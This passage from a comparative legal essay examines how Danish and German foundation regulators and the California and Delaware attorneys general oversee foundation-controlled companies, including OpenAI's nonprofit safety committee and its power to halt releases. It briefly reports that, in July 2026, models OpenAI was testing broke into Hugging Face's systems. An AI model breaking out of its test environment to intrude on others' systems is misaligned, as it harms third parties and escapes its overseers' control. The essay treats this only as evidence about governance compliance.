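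A list of tests that made sense when the founder signed the charter might be useless three years later, and the board would need the Authority's permission to replace it. Under the 2026 bill, charter changes would have to be expedient, so the Authority would then have to judge whether the new tests were good enough.

### Its strongest interventions

The toughest known intervention by the Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) concerned an unnamed foundation's grants, loans and fees, not a company's products. The Authority issued the decision in 2017, after receiving a letter in July 2016. The decision's title also mentions the removal of board members and liability for damages. This case and another, over fees that a foundation had paid its chair for extra work, both belong at step 1 of the scale.

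The Authority gets closer to business decisions when it reviews changes in ownership. A growing company often needs capital that its foundation cannot supply, so the foundation asks the Authority for permission to reduce its stake. Feldthusen writes that the Authority agrees if the company's circumstances and market competition justify the request. It usually requires the foundation to keep control, which foundations do by holding shares with extra votes.

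The Authority therefore does consider business arguments and attach conditions to its consent. These cases belong at step 4, because the Authority is reviewing the foundation's decision to give up part of its stake. The usual condition preserves the foundation's power over the company and leaves the foundation to decide how to use it, whereas in the hospital cases California told the buyer how many beds to keep.

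### A new board for Novo Nordisk

In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used that power on a large scale. The company's chairman, Helge Lund, resigned after a dispute over how fast it should change (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. Lund, his deputy and five other directors left.

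The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to succeed Lund. Sørensen was a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk and had joined its board as an observer earlier that year. The foundation announced his observer role in *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, on the day the company said its chief executive would leave. Shareholders elected Sørensen on November 14. Asianet Newsable called the outcome unsurprising, given the foundation's large majority of the votes.

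The criticism was mostly about who held power. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman's Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who's in Charge* (2025) pointed out that Sørensen now had influence over both the company and its controlling shareholder. This is far from the "arm's length relationship" the foundation describes as its policy, although Sørensen said he would stay for no more than three years.

Danish law does little to prevent a foundation from moving closer to its company in this way. The act mainly limits the company's influence over the foundation. The company's managers may not appoint members of the foundation's board, and the foundation's chair may not be an executive of the company unless the Authority makes an exception. Sørensen became chair of the company's board, which is not an executive post, so the rule did not bar his appointment.

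Nobody is known to have complained to the Authority about the new board, and there is no sign that the Authority intervened. This is weak evidence about the limits of its power, because electing new directors is a normal use of a majority shareholder's votes and gave the Authority no obvious breach to investigate.

The episode is better evidence of what a foundation can do without a regulator. The company called the shareholders' meeting on October 21, and the new board was in place 24 days later. A foundation that discovered a dangerous product could presumably remove the directors responsible just as quickly. That may be fast enough for a drug that takes years to develop, but in that time an AI company could release a model and millions of people could use it.

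### Lundbeck's sedative and Carlsberg's breweries

In 2011 several American states were executing prisoners with pentobarbital, a sedative made by Lundbeck, a Danish drug company controlled by the Lundbeck Foundation. Human rights campaigners and doctors demanded that Lundbeck keep the drug from being used in executions. That July, the company changed its distribution system so that prisons in states with the death penalty could no longer order it. Later that year, Lundbeck sold the drug to an American company.

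Deciding which customers may buy a drug is plainly an operating decision, and few uses of a medicine could be further from a drug company's usual aims. Yet the campaigners took their demands to Lundbeck, and its managers made the change. The campaigners had good reason to go to the company first, because it could alter its distribution within weeks, while a regulator would have had to find that the foundation's board had broken the law or its charter by failing to intervene. No complaint to the foundation's regulator is known, and the events predate the present act.

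Carlsberg, the brewer that the Carlsberg Foundation controls, owned a large business in Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A month later, under public pressure, the company announced that it would sell the business. It had just found a buyer when the Russian state took control of the business in July 2023. Here too, the company's leaders decided what to do about a controversial operation, and nobody is known to have asked the Authority to make the foundation intervene.

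These two cases would be stronger evidence if someone had complained and the Authority had replied that the matter was outside its powers. They show only where people expected a remedy. The Authority may also have raised such matters with a foundation in private. The argument that Danish supervision does not extend to operating decisions therefore rests mainly on the law and on what officials have said about it, and the lack of cases adds only a little support.

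### Rockwool in Russia

Rockwool, a Danish company that makes stone wool insulation, kept its four Russian factories after the invasion. The Rockwool Foundation is its largest shareholder, but with about 23% of the capital and well under half of the votes, it cannot outvote the others. Rockwool is therefore not a controlled company in the way that Novo Nordisk is, though people sometimes group it with Carlsberg as foundation-owned. A foundation whose stake gives it no control over a company falls under the 2014 act only if it also runs some other business.

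The case matters because the agency that supervises Danish foundations did look closely at how the company operated. In early 2023 the investigative outlet Danwatch and the public broadcaster DR were reporting critically on Rockwool's business in Russia. The Authority received a tip that the company had supplied the Russian military, and on February 28 it wrote to Rockwool with six questions. Rockwool (2023) published them with its reply. The Authority wanted to know, among other things:

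- what the group did in Russia, and how its companies there were tied to Rockwool through ownership and control;
- where it made the products it sold there;
- whether it had sold products for the Russian military's use;
- how it kept its products from people and organizations under sanctions.

The Authority was acting here as an enforcer of export sanctions, which is another of its jobs, though a foundation regulator at step 6 might ask much the same questions. In *Opfordring til supplerende dokumentation*, Flege (2023), a head of office at the Authority, asked Rockwool for internal documents on its halt to exports and gave the export control office's address for the reply. Flege added that Rockwool did not have to answer and that anything it sent could become evidence in a criminal case. As a foundation supervisor, the Authority could have demanded the information it needed.

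Rockwool replied that it had complied with all sanctions and that since June 2022 it had been only a passive shareholder in its Russian companies, which ran themselves and needed no materials or staff from abroad. It acknowledged that Russian naval vessels had in some cases used its insulation, sold by independent distributors. It said the Russian companies had stopped making and selling insulation for ships in March 2022.

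Rockwool complained that the Authority had confirmed the investigation to journalists before telling management, and that the company's market value had then fallen by more than 11%. The Authority closed the case on March 28. Svendsen (2023), in *Erhvervsstyrelsens undersøgelse af Rockwool A/S’ eksport til Rusland*, wrote that the Authority saw no reason for further action and had passed information about imports to the customs agency. Neither Flege's letter nor Svendsen's refers to foundation law.

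Rockwool's defense was that the parent owns the shares and the subsidiary runs the business, so the parent has no part in what the subsidiary sells. A foundation that keeps its distance from a company could use the same defense. Svendsen's letter is less than a page long and does not address the argument, so it does not show whether the Authority accepted it.

The critics did not ask for foundation supervision either. Danwatch (2023) told Rockwool that it had not requested an investigation and had never accused the company of breaking sanctions. It wrote that Rockwool must decide whether to keep its Russian business. The tip to the Authority concerned supplies to an army, and the Authority treated it as a question of sanctions. As far as is known, nobody asked the Authority to decide whether a foundation had failed in its duty by letting the company stay in Russia.

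Such a decision would have been hard to make well. In a letter to the two news organizations, Rockwool said that some companies could close their Russian operations by no longer sending them parts, but that its own Russian factories could run without the parent company, so pulling out would not have stopped production. It also pointed out that its European competitors had kept their Russian companies.

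Later events make the choice look worse. In January 2026 President Putin signed a decree that gave control of the four factories to a small Moscow company with secret owners, Colliander (2026) reported in *Vägrade lämna Ryssland*. Rockwool still formally owns the factories. In June the Russian subsidiary announced that it would spend 10 billion rubles converting its production to supply the Russian military, according to Elmelund (2026) in *Rockwools datterselskab vil nu levere massivt til russisk militær*. By August the subsidiary was suing its parent for 8.6 billion rubles, about 660 million Danish kroner.

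It is not clear that a regulator should have forced Rockwool out of Russia in 2022. Carlsberg, which had decided to leave, lost control of its Russian breweries two and a half years before Rockwool lost its factories. A regulator with the power of expediency review would have had to predict how the Russian government would treat each company, and whether an early sale would keep the factories out of the war effort or hand them to it sooner.

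## Germany: legality review, and companies whose foundations escape it

German law confines foundation authorities to legality review, so they do not have to make predictions like that. They also have no say over some of the country's best-known foundation-owned companies, because the owners call themselves foundations but have a legal form the authorities do not supervise.

### Why the authorities stop at legality

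In 1972 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that private foundations have constitutional rights against the state. Lawyers usually cite this ruling as the source of the rule that regulators may review only whether a foundation follows the law. Officials also cannot refuse to recognize a new foundation because they think its purpose is foolish. Under the Civil Code amendments in Bundesgesetzblatt (2021), the federal law gazette, they must recognize a foundation if its founding deed meets the legal requirements and it seems able to pursue its purpose in the long run, unless it would endanger the public good.

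The German state supervises foundations largely on the founder's behalf. Winkler told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that the state supervises foundations to guarantee that their boards permanently carry out what the founder decided to do with the money. In the Hershey case, Judge Morgan instead started from the idea that property given to charity partly belongs to the public. A German authority therefore has less reason than Pennsylvania's attorney general to defend a factory town, but it should take a founder's instructions about the company seriously.

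Each state's foundation act defines the powers of its foundation authority. In Baden-Württemberg, where Bosch, Zeiss and ZF have their headquarters, section 11 of the act lets the authority order a measure "required by law or the foundation's charter" and set a deadline for it, according to *FAQ Stiftungen*, a guide by the state's regional governments (Regierungspräsidien). If neither the law nor the Tarn Foundation's charter specified how often a company must test its cocoa, the authority could not order a testing schedule.

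Until July 2023, the private law of foundations was split between the federal Civil Code and the state acts. The federal government's reform bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts* (2021), set out to solve this problem. The reform moved the rules on a board's duties into the Code and left supervision to the states. Some of the new rules matter a good deal to foundations that own companies.

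Section 83c requires the board to preserve the foundation's core assets "undiminished". Roth (2023), in *Stiftungsvermögen und seine Erhaltung*, pointed out that the Code does not settle whether this means keeping the assets themselves or keeping their value, and that the bill's explanatory notes support both readings. If a lead scandal halved the price of Tarn's shares, the foundation would still have every share it started with, so on the first reading it would have lost nothing. On the second, the authority would have a reason to ask what the board did to prevent the loss.

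Section 84a protects foundation boards under the business judgment rule if they follow the law and the charter, as the law firm GÖRG explains in its *Legal Update Stiftungsrechtsreform* (2023). The firm urges boards to record their reasons for important decisions. An authority that can correct only unlawful decisions has little reason to intervene when a board has made an informed decision within the law and the charter, even if it turns out badly.

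The Code also requires boards and authorities to respect the founder's will. The explanatory notes to a foundation bill in North Rhine-Westphalia cited this provision as evidence that supervision is limited to legality. Andrick, a law professor who commented on the bill, objected that the provision mentions only the founder's will, not legal supervision. He is right about the wording, but a duty to follow the founder's will does not allow an authority to impose its own preferences. The provision could still bring more of a company's conduct within legality review if the founder had firm views on how the company should behave.

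### What the courts have allowed

In 1989, an authority in North Rhine-Westphalia suspended the chair of a foundation that supported ethnic minorities and helped ethnic Germans resettle, partly because he had done little to clear up a possible crime involving the foundation. The authority later ordered the foundation to dismiss him, and its board expelled him. He challenged the suspension, but in 1994 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected his case because he had already lost the post.

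According to the summary in *Stiftungen in der verwaltungsgerichtlichen Rechtsprechung* (Schulte, Fiedler and colleagues, 2009), the court described suspension as a remedy for cases in which a board member's continued work would inevitably cause "disadvantages of any kind for the foundation". This power is broad, but it covers only harm to the foundation. If Tarn's chocolate poisoned a child, that would count only if the foundation suffered as well. The case is closest to step 1 of the scale because it concerned a possible crime within the foundation's own affairs.

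People outside the foundation can rarely force an authority to act. In *Erfolgloser Dritteilantrag gegen Anerkennung einer Familienstiftung* (2024), Munich's administrative court (VG München) rejected an heir's attempt to stop the state from recognizing a family foundation. According to the decision's headnotes, supervision generally affects outsiders only "reflexhaft", as a side effect, because the rules exist to protect the founder. The child's parents could sue Tarn, but a suit against the authority for not intervening would probably fail.

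### When a company's conduct becomes a legal question

The company's conduct can still concern the authority if it threatens the foundation's assets. If Tarn kept shipping untested bars and faced claims larger than its value, the foundation's shares could become worthless. A foundation board that knew this and did nothing would probably violate section 83c, and the authority could order it to use its votes. That would be an intervention at step 2, as under the Danish rule on extraordinary steps.

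A German authority, like a Danish one, could reach step 6 if the foundation's charter prescribes how the company must behave. For example, if the Tarn Foundation's charter required the board to dismiss company directors who shipped untested chocolate, section 84a would not protect a board that kept those directors.

As a last resort, an authority can dissolve a foundation that endangers the public good. Dissolution would be a poor way to stop a product, because the company the foundation controlled could carry on under a new owner.

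### An eight-hour day in the Zeiss charter

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss foundation in 1889. It owns all the shares of Zeiss, which makes optical instruments, and of the glass company Schott. Its charter, which Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) publishes in German and English, goes into unusual detail about how the companies must treat their employees:

- The regular working day may not exceed eight hours.
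- Nobody has to work overtime or on public holidays against their will, and most employees who do so receive at least 25% extra.
- Employees who have been there for a year are entitled to at least 15 working days of paid leave.
- Once a company has paid someone a certain wage for more than a year, it cannot cut it on its own authority, even if working hours fall.

Collective agreements can depart from all of these rules where the law allows. The charter also requires the company to compensate employees who lose their pension rights when it dismisses them through no fault of their own, if they joined before the age of 40 and served for at least five years. The compensation is the monthly pension they had earned multiplied by a quarter of their months of service. Someone who had earned a pension of €200 a month after ten years would receive €6,000 (30 × €200).

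The charter also restricts the companies' finances. The foundation may sell shares only if a company's survival is at risk. A company pays out between nothing and 14% of its annual profit, depending on how much of its balance sheet is equity. An authority could check whether these rules were followed without deciding whether Zeiss was well run.

The charter leaves most of the enforcement to employees. They can sue their employer for their pensions. Any employee, and any descendant of Abbe up to the third generation who lives in Germany, can go to court within twelve months to overturn a change to the charter, without having to show that the change harmed them personally.

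The state foundation authority must approve charter changes before they take effect. It approved changes in 2009 and 2024, but these concerned the foundation's governing bodies, not its labor rules. There is no known case of the authority making the foundation enforce the eight-hour day or any other labor rule. Such a case would belong at step 6, because working hours are an operating decision.

The authority may be absent partly because employees have had little need of it, since they have their own claims and works councils to represent them. Another possible reason is that the foundation's board consists of the ministers responsible for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, currently Petra Olschowski and Christian Tischner (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2026). An official who ordered the foundation to enforce its charter would be giving orders to a minister of the official's own state.

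The ministers do not run the companies either. They appoint a three-member shareholder council, which votes the foundation's shares. The council's chair sits on both companies' supervisory boards. The companies' executives are responsible for the business, but the charter requires them to follow its provisions.

A founder who wrote safety tests into an AI foundation's charter could also give employees the right to sue, as at Zeiss, since they would be more likely than a state official to notice an attempt to remove the tests. Detailed charter rules can become outdated, though. Zeiss's fifteen days of leave was generous in Abbe's time, but German law now guarantees at least 20 to anyone who works a five-day week. The Zeiss charter allows changes only when circumstances have made a rule unworkable or clearly contrary to what the founder wanted.

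### Krupp and the decline of Thyssenkrupp

The Krupp foundation (Krupp-Stiftung) in Essen is a large shareholder in Thyssenkrupp, the steel and engineering group. By its own account, it held about 21% of the shares in December 2018. It can influence the company but cannot outvote the other shareholders, so Thyssenkrupp is not a controlled company in the strict sense. The foundation inherited its wealth from Alfried Krupp, the last sole owner of the Krupp company, and its main task is to spend the income from its shares on charitable purposes.

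Thyssenkrupp has cut thousands of jobs, and it sold its elevator business in 2020. The Krupp Foundation has taken public positions on such changes. In May 2019 the company abandoned plans to merge its European steel business with that of Tata, an Indian group, and to split the rest of the company in two. The foundation said in its *Statement zu der Ad-Hoc-Mitteilung der thyssenkrupp AG vom 10. Mai 2019* (2019) that it had supported both plans and wanted secure jobs and lasting dividends. In a later *Statement by the Foundation on the Decisions of the Supervisory Board*, it welcomed the spin-off of the company's naval shipbuilding division and a contract extension for the chief executive, Miguel López.

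Nobody is known to have complained to the foundation authority about the job cuts, the sales or the foundation's dependence on a single company. As in Denmark, the lack of known complaints is weak evidence, but the law gives better reasons to expect that a complaint about jobs would have failed. Employees who lose their jobs are outsiders to the foundation, and job cuts do not stop it from spending its income on charity. Section 84a would also protect the foundation's board if it informed itself before backing a restructuring.

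A complaint about the concentration of assets would have had a better chance. If Thyssenkrupp's shares lost most of their value, the authority could ask whether the board had preserved the core assets. The board could answer that Krupp had left it those shares and that selling them would go against his will. Much of the case would then depend on Roth's question of whether a board must preserve the particular assets it received or their value. The case would still fall under step 2, and the authority would not have to decide how Thyssenkrupp should make steel.

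The authorities are also poorly placed to investigate a steelmaker. Bezirksregierung Düsseldorf's *Stiften im Regierungsbezirk Düsseldorf* (2025) counts more than 1,550 foundations in the district that includes Essen. Political ties may discourage an investigation too. In 2018 the Krupp foundation's board included Armin Laschet, then premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, so a supervisor would have had to question a leading member of the state's government, as at Zeiss.

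### Bosch and Mahle: foundations without a foundation authority

The charity that owns most of Bosch is a limited liability company, so no foundation authority supervises it. Robert Bosch expressly rejected the supervised form because he did not want the state to oversee his plans for the company or his charitable work, according to *Stiftungen in Körperschaftsform* (Adloff and Velez 2001), a study of German organizations that use the name "foundation" without having the legal form. He gave oversight to the charity's shareholders instead.

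The arrangement leaves the charity's purpose less secure than it would be in a supervised foundation. Adloff and Velez explain that such a company's shareholders must always be able to change its charter by unanimous vote. The tax office can withdraw the charity's exemption, even retroactively, but it checks only whether the purposes are charitable, not whether they are still the ones Bosch chose. Dieter Berg, who then managed the charity, told Adloff and Velez that he saw "no essential difference" between it and a supervised foundation. He thought annual reports let the public see whether the charity was following Bosch's wishes, though he conceded that few people watch small foundations.

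Tax law also helped to separate the charity from the business. In the early 1960s Bosch's heirs transferred shares to the charity, raising its holding to about 86% of the company. To keep its tax exemption, the charity then gave up its votes to a body now called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which owned only 0.01% of the company when Adloff and Velez wrote. The Robert Bosch Stiftung quotes Hans Merkle, who then ran Bosch, as saying in 1972 that the arrangement let the charity work for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices".

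Bosch's business practices came into question after 2015, when Volkswagen was found to have used software to cheat emissions tests on diesel cars. Bosch had supplied engine control units and their software to Volkswagen and other carmakers. In May 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff. Only €2 million of this was a penalty, and the other €88 million took away the company's gains. In the United States, Bosch agreed in 2017 to pay car owners $327.5 million. In 2019 it settled with state attorneys general, who relied on consumer and environmental law.

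None of these actions depended on who owned Bosch, so the diesel case is not on the scale. It is also poor evidence that legality review protects companies from foundation authorities, because no such authority supervised Bosch's charity. Even if the charity had been a supervised foundation, the authority could not have faulted its board for failing to use votes it no longer had. The authority could have intervened when the charity gave the votes away, but that was an ownership decision at step 4.

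Founders can avoid foundation supervision by choosing another legal form, as those of the car-parts maker Mahle did. The brothers Hermann and Ernst Mahle first tried to set up a supervised foundation. Dietrich Spitter, who chaired the charity's shareholders' meeting, told Adloff and Velez that the foundation authority objected that the purposes, which ranged from health care to education, were too broad. The brothers did not want to narrow them, so in 1964 they created a limited liability company instead.

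When Adloff and Velez wrote, the Mahle charity held 99.9% of the company, but a separate body with the remaining 0.1% made the decisions. Spitter said the charity had no influence on the company's policy. The authority had intervened at step 3, over the charitable purpose, and as a result never supervised the foundation. An AI company's founders could avoid supervision in the same way if they expected an authority to interfere with releases. A state that wanted supervision to cover AI companies would therefore have to apply it to anyone who controls such a company for a charitable purpose, whatever the legal form.

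### Zeppelin, ZF and the city council

More than 90% of ZF, another large car-parts maker, belongs to the Zeppelin foundation (Zeppelin-Stiftung), which is not a separate legal entity. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, the airship builder, set it up as an independent foundation in 1908, but it was dissolved in 1947 and its assets passed to the city of Friedrichshafen. The city now runs it as a special-purpose fund that pays for social and cultural projects. According to the Zeppelin-Stiftung, the city council rewrote the foundation's charter in 2006 and 2007.

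Albrecht von Brandenstein-Zeppelin, the count's great-grandson, argued that the state should restore the independent foundation and follow the count's original wishes. Restoration would have taken ZF away from the city and placed ZF's main owner under ordinary foundation supervision. The regional foundation authority refused in December 2016 (Regierungspräsidium Tübingen, 2016). Clifford Chance (2016), the law firm that opposed the count's descendants, reported that one of the authority's reasons was the passage of time, which together with other circumstances meant that the descendants had forfeited any right to ask for restoration.

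The descendants sued, and the administrative court in Sigmaringen dismissed their claims. The authority's president, Klaus Tappeser, called the judgment an important hint that the descendants should reconsider their efforts, according to the Regierungspräsidium Tübingen. They had asked the authority to revive a foundation, and the dispute was about who should own ZF, so it is closest to step 4, although the authority declined to change anything. The request did not cover operating decisions such as how ZF treated its workers or designed its gearboxes.

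Friedrichshafen's residents have some influence over ZF's owner that the public lacks at Bosch, because they can vote out city councillors who let ZF behave badly. A driver elsewhere with a faulty ZF gearbox has no such vote and would have to rely on the courts and car regulators.

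## What California and Delaware obtained over OpenAI's safety decisions

On September 5, 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board in a letter that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to make its products safe. No Danish or German foundation authority is known to have made such a demand about a company's product. In October the two states obtained written commitments covering part of the demand, which left a committee of the nonprofit's board with the power to stop an unsafe release. The states can question the people in charge and go to court, but they do not decide what OpenAI releases.

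### A letter in the middle of a review

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, after discussions with her office, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and nonprofit groups. It still wanted both attorneys general to accept a new plan under which the operating company would become a public benefit corporation.

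In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. Bonta and Jennings cited his case in their letter, along with a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

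In late August, 44 attorneys general had already warned OpenAI and other technology companies that any company knowingly harming children would be held accountable. Any state can send such a warning, but Bonta and Jennings could also invoke OpenAI's charitable purpose, and they tied safety to the restructuring that OpenAI wanted. They wrote, according to WJBC, that "as we continue our dialogue" about the restructuring, safety had to become more of "a governing force" in the technology's future.

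The attorneys general could not have written that to most of OpenAI's competitors. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also profess to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but neither has a charity as its parent.

The letter's effect is unclear. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the company was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns, and Sam Altman and other executives met Bonta that month. Bonta then told Bloomberg News that he was encouraged. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he also noted OpenAI had an incentive beyond its users' safety, because he and Jennings were reviewing its restructuring. But OpenAI had announced stronger protections for teenagers three days before the letter, so the Raine family's lawsuit and the bad publicity may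 explain those changes just as well.

### Who can stop a release

Bonta's office and the nonprofit signed the California memorandum on October 27, 2025. The company is not a party to it, and the nonprofit makes the promises and has to see that the company keeps them. But the lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating business.

Four of the 28 paragraphs deal directly with the safety of OpenAI's products.

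Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They cannot consider, for example, whether the company would lose customers by holding back a model.

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", so it can examine how OpenAI trains and tests a model before release. The nonprofit and the company must put the approval right in a contract and give the attorney general a copy. Others can't tell how far the right goes, because the memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

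Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can order safety measures and can even block a model that meets the risk thresholds for release. OpenAI sets such thresholds itself in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. For example, if a new model scores just below the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but the committee thinks the tests were too easy, the committee can hold the model back until the staff have run harder ones.

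Paragraph 12 comes closest to governing how OpenAI treats its users, and it is the vaguest of the four. Under it, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but it names no measure and sets no standard. Bonta had told Bloomberg that he thought OpenAI should verify its users' ages, but the memorandum does not mention age checks. OpenAI could abolish its parental controls, keep some other protection for teenagers, and still argue that it was complying. Kamala Harris's conditions for the Daughters of Charity hospitals were far easier to enforce because an inspector could check compliance by counting beds.

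The committee's independence depends mainly on its chair. Under paragraph 10 he sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's other members may sit on both boards. OpenAI had named four members in all before the restructuring, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. In the same article Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought it needed more independence.

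The Foundation's control over the company's board also has a small gap. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that this right of removal is not exclusive. Someone else might therefore be able to remove a director who angered investors by supporting the committee, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

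### What the attorney general hears about

Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's board are available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers of the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations, so Bonta could ask at any of these meetings which models the company plans to release and what the committee thinks of them.

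Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of its special shares;
- moving either headquarters out of California.

The nonprofit must also tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, such as the loss of its power to halt releases. He would also learn beforehand if the headquarters were moving to Texas. He has no right to notice of a release, even if the committee has serious doubts about the model.

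Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions on the notice list. The memorandum would not make OpenAI pay for specialists to check a model's test results. California's hospital law goes further and lets him charge the parties for experts who monitor whether a buyer keeps its promises.

The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes under paragraph 24. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone, whereas most of Harris's hospital conditions ran for ten years. It sets no penalty for a broken promise. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, but a judge would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring of this size over one broken promise about safety. Bonta also reserved his rights in any other litigation, so the memorandum did not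 prevent California's lawsuit of November 2026.

A judge could enforce some of these terms fairly easily. If the company released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, the breach would be obvious. Enforcement would be harder if the committee approved a dangerous model, because Paragraph 11 allows the committee to halt a release but does not require it to halt any particular one. Bonta would have to show that the company's directors had considered something besides the mission, or that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties of loyalty and care. The memorandum leaves those duties to Delaware law, which a San Francisco judge would have to apply.

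The settlement is at step 5 of the scale (conditions attached to an approval), and most of its conditions concern who makes safety decisions and on what grounds. A similar settlement for Tarn Chocolate would let a committee of the Tarn Foundation hold back any batch of bars. It would also forbid Tarn's directors from considering profit when they discussed lead in the chocolate. The regulator would not test the cocoa, and would not hear about a batch before it reached the shops.

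### Delaware's terms, and what California added

Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the day after Bonta's office signed the memorandum. The statement's safety terms are nearly the same as the memorandum's. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues" and lists the same power to halt releases regardless of risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found Delaware counterparts for the rule on directors' considerations, the protection of teenagers, the annual report, the meetings and the notice of corporate changes.

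Most of the terms California added concern the state itself. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep both headquarters in California, to the extent that the nonprofit can still advance its mission there, and its preamble praises the thousands of jobs the company has created. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists both OpenAI's staying in the state and the priority for safety among the concessions he secured.

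This term fits Brody's earlier warning that elected attorneys general would use charities to protect local jobs, since a mission to benefit all of humanity gives no reason to prefer San Francisco to Seattle.

The two states also worded one term about the boards differently. Delaware wanted at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. California's paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's.

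### The committee's record

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, soon after the settlement, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

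Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, found the testimony encouraging but pointed out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee intervened. The committee had its authority by September 2024, so the two delays may predate the settlement. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

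In September 2026, the same campaigners assessed compliance with each of the settlement's terms. They marked a term "presumed compliant" if they had found no public sign of a breach.

| Commitment | Paragraph in California / Delaware | Campaigners' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | 8 / 6 | Potentially noncompliant |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | 9 / 7 | Presumed compliant |
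| The committee can halt releases | 11 / 9 | Compliant |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers | 12 / 10 | Partially compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources | 13 / 11 | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | 14 / 12 | To be determined |
| The company publishes an annual report on the mission | 17 / 15 | To be determined |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general | 18 / 16 | Presumed compliant |

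The first verdict relies largely on the events of July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's precautions failed, but directors who thought only of the mission could also have misjudged the risk. To prove a breach of paragraph 8, the states would need minutes, emails or testimony showing what the directors had considered.

The campaigners' complaint about staff is better founded. They found no sign that anyone worked full time to help the nonprofit oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away its money. The committee consists of part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with the settlement, which gives a committee of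 the nonprofit final authority on safety.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Paragraph 13 is less specific. It requires the company to supply, free of charge, the services and people that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could therefore have demanded its own safety staff. If the committee lacks one, the nonprofit's directors are at least as responsible as the company's managers.

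### Nine directors on both boards

As of September 9, 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The 11 include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed that day to the nonprofit's board alone. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards.

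The critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second independent director. It clearly satisfies Delaware's version but might not satisfy a strict reading of California's, since he was not a director when the nonprofit signed. Bonta has little reason to object, because an AI safety researcher with no seat on the company's board is probably more useful to the committee than a businessman who gave up his seat.

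The report card also lists business dealings that raise conflicts of interest. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Their shareholdings do not prove that the price was unfair. But charity regulators know how to investigate this kind of problem, which is close to step 1 of the scale, and could do so without assessing any AI model.

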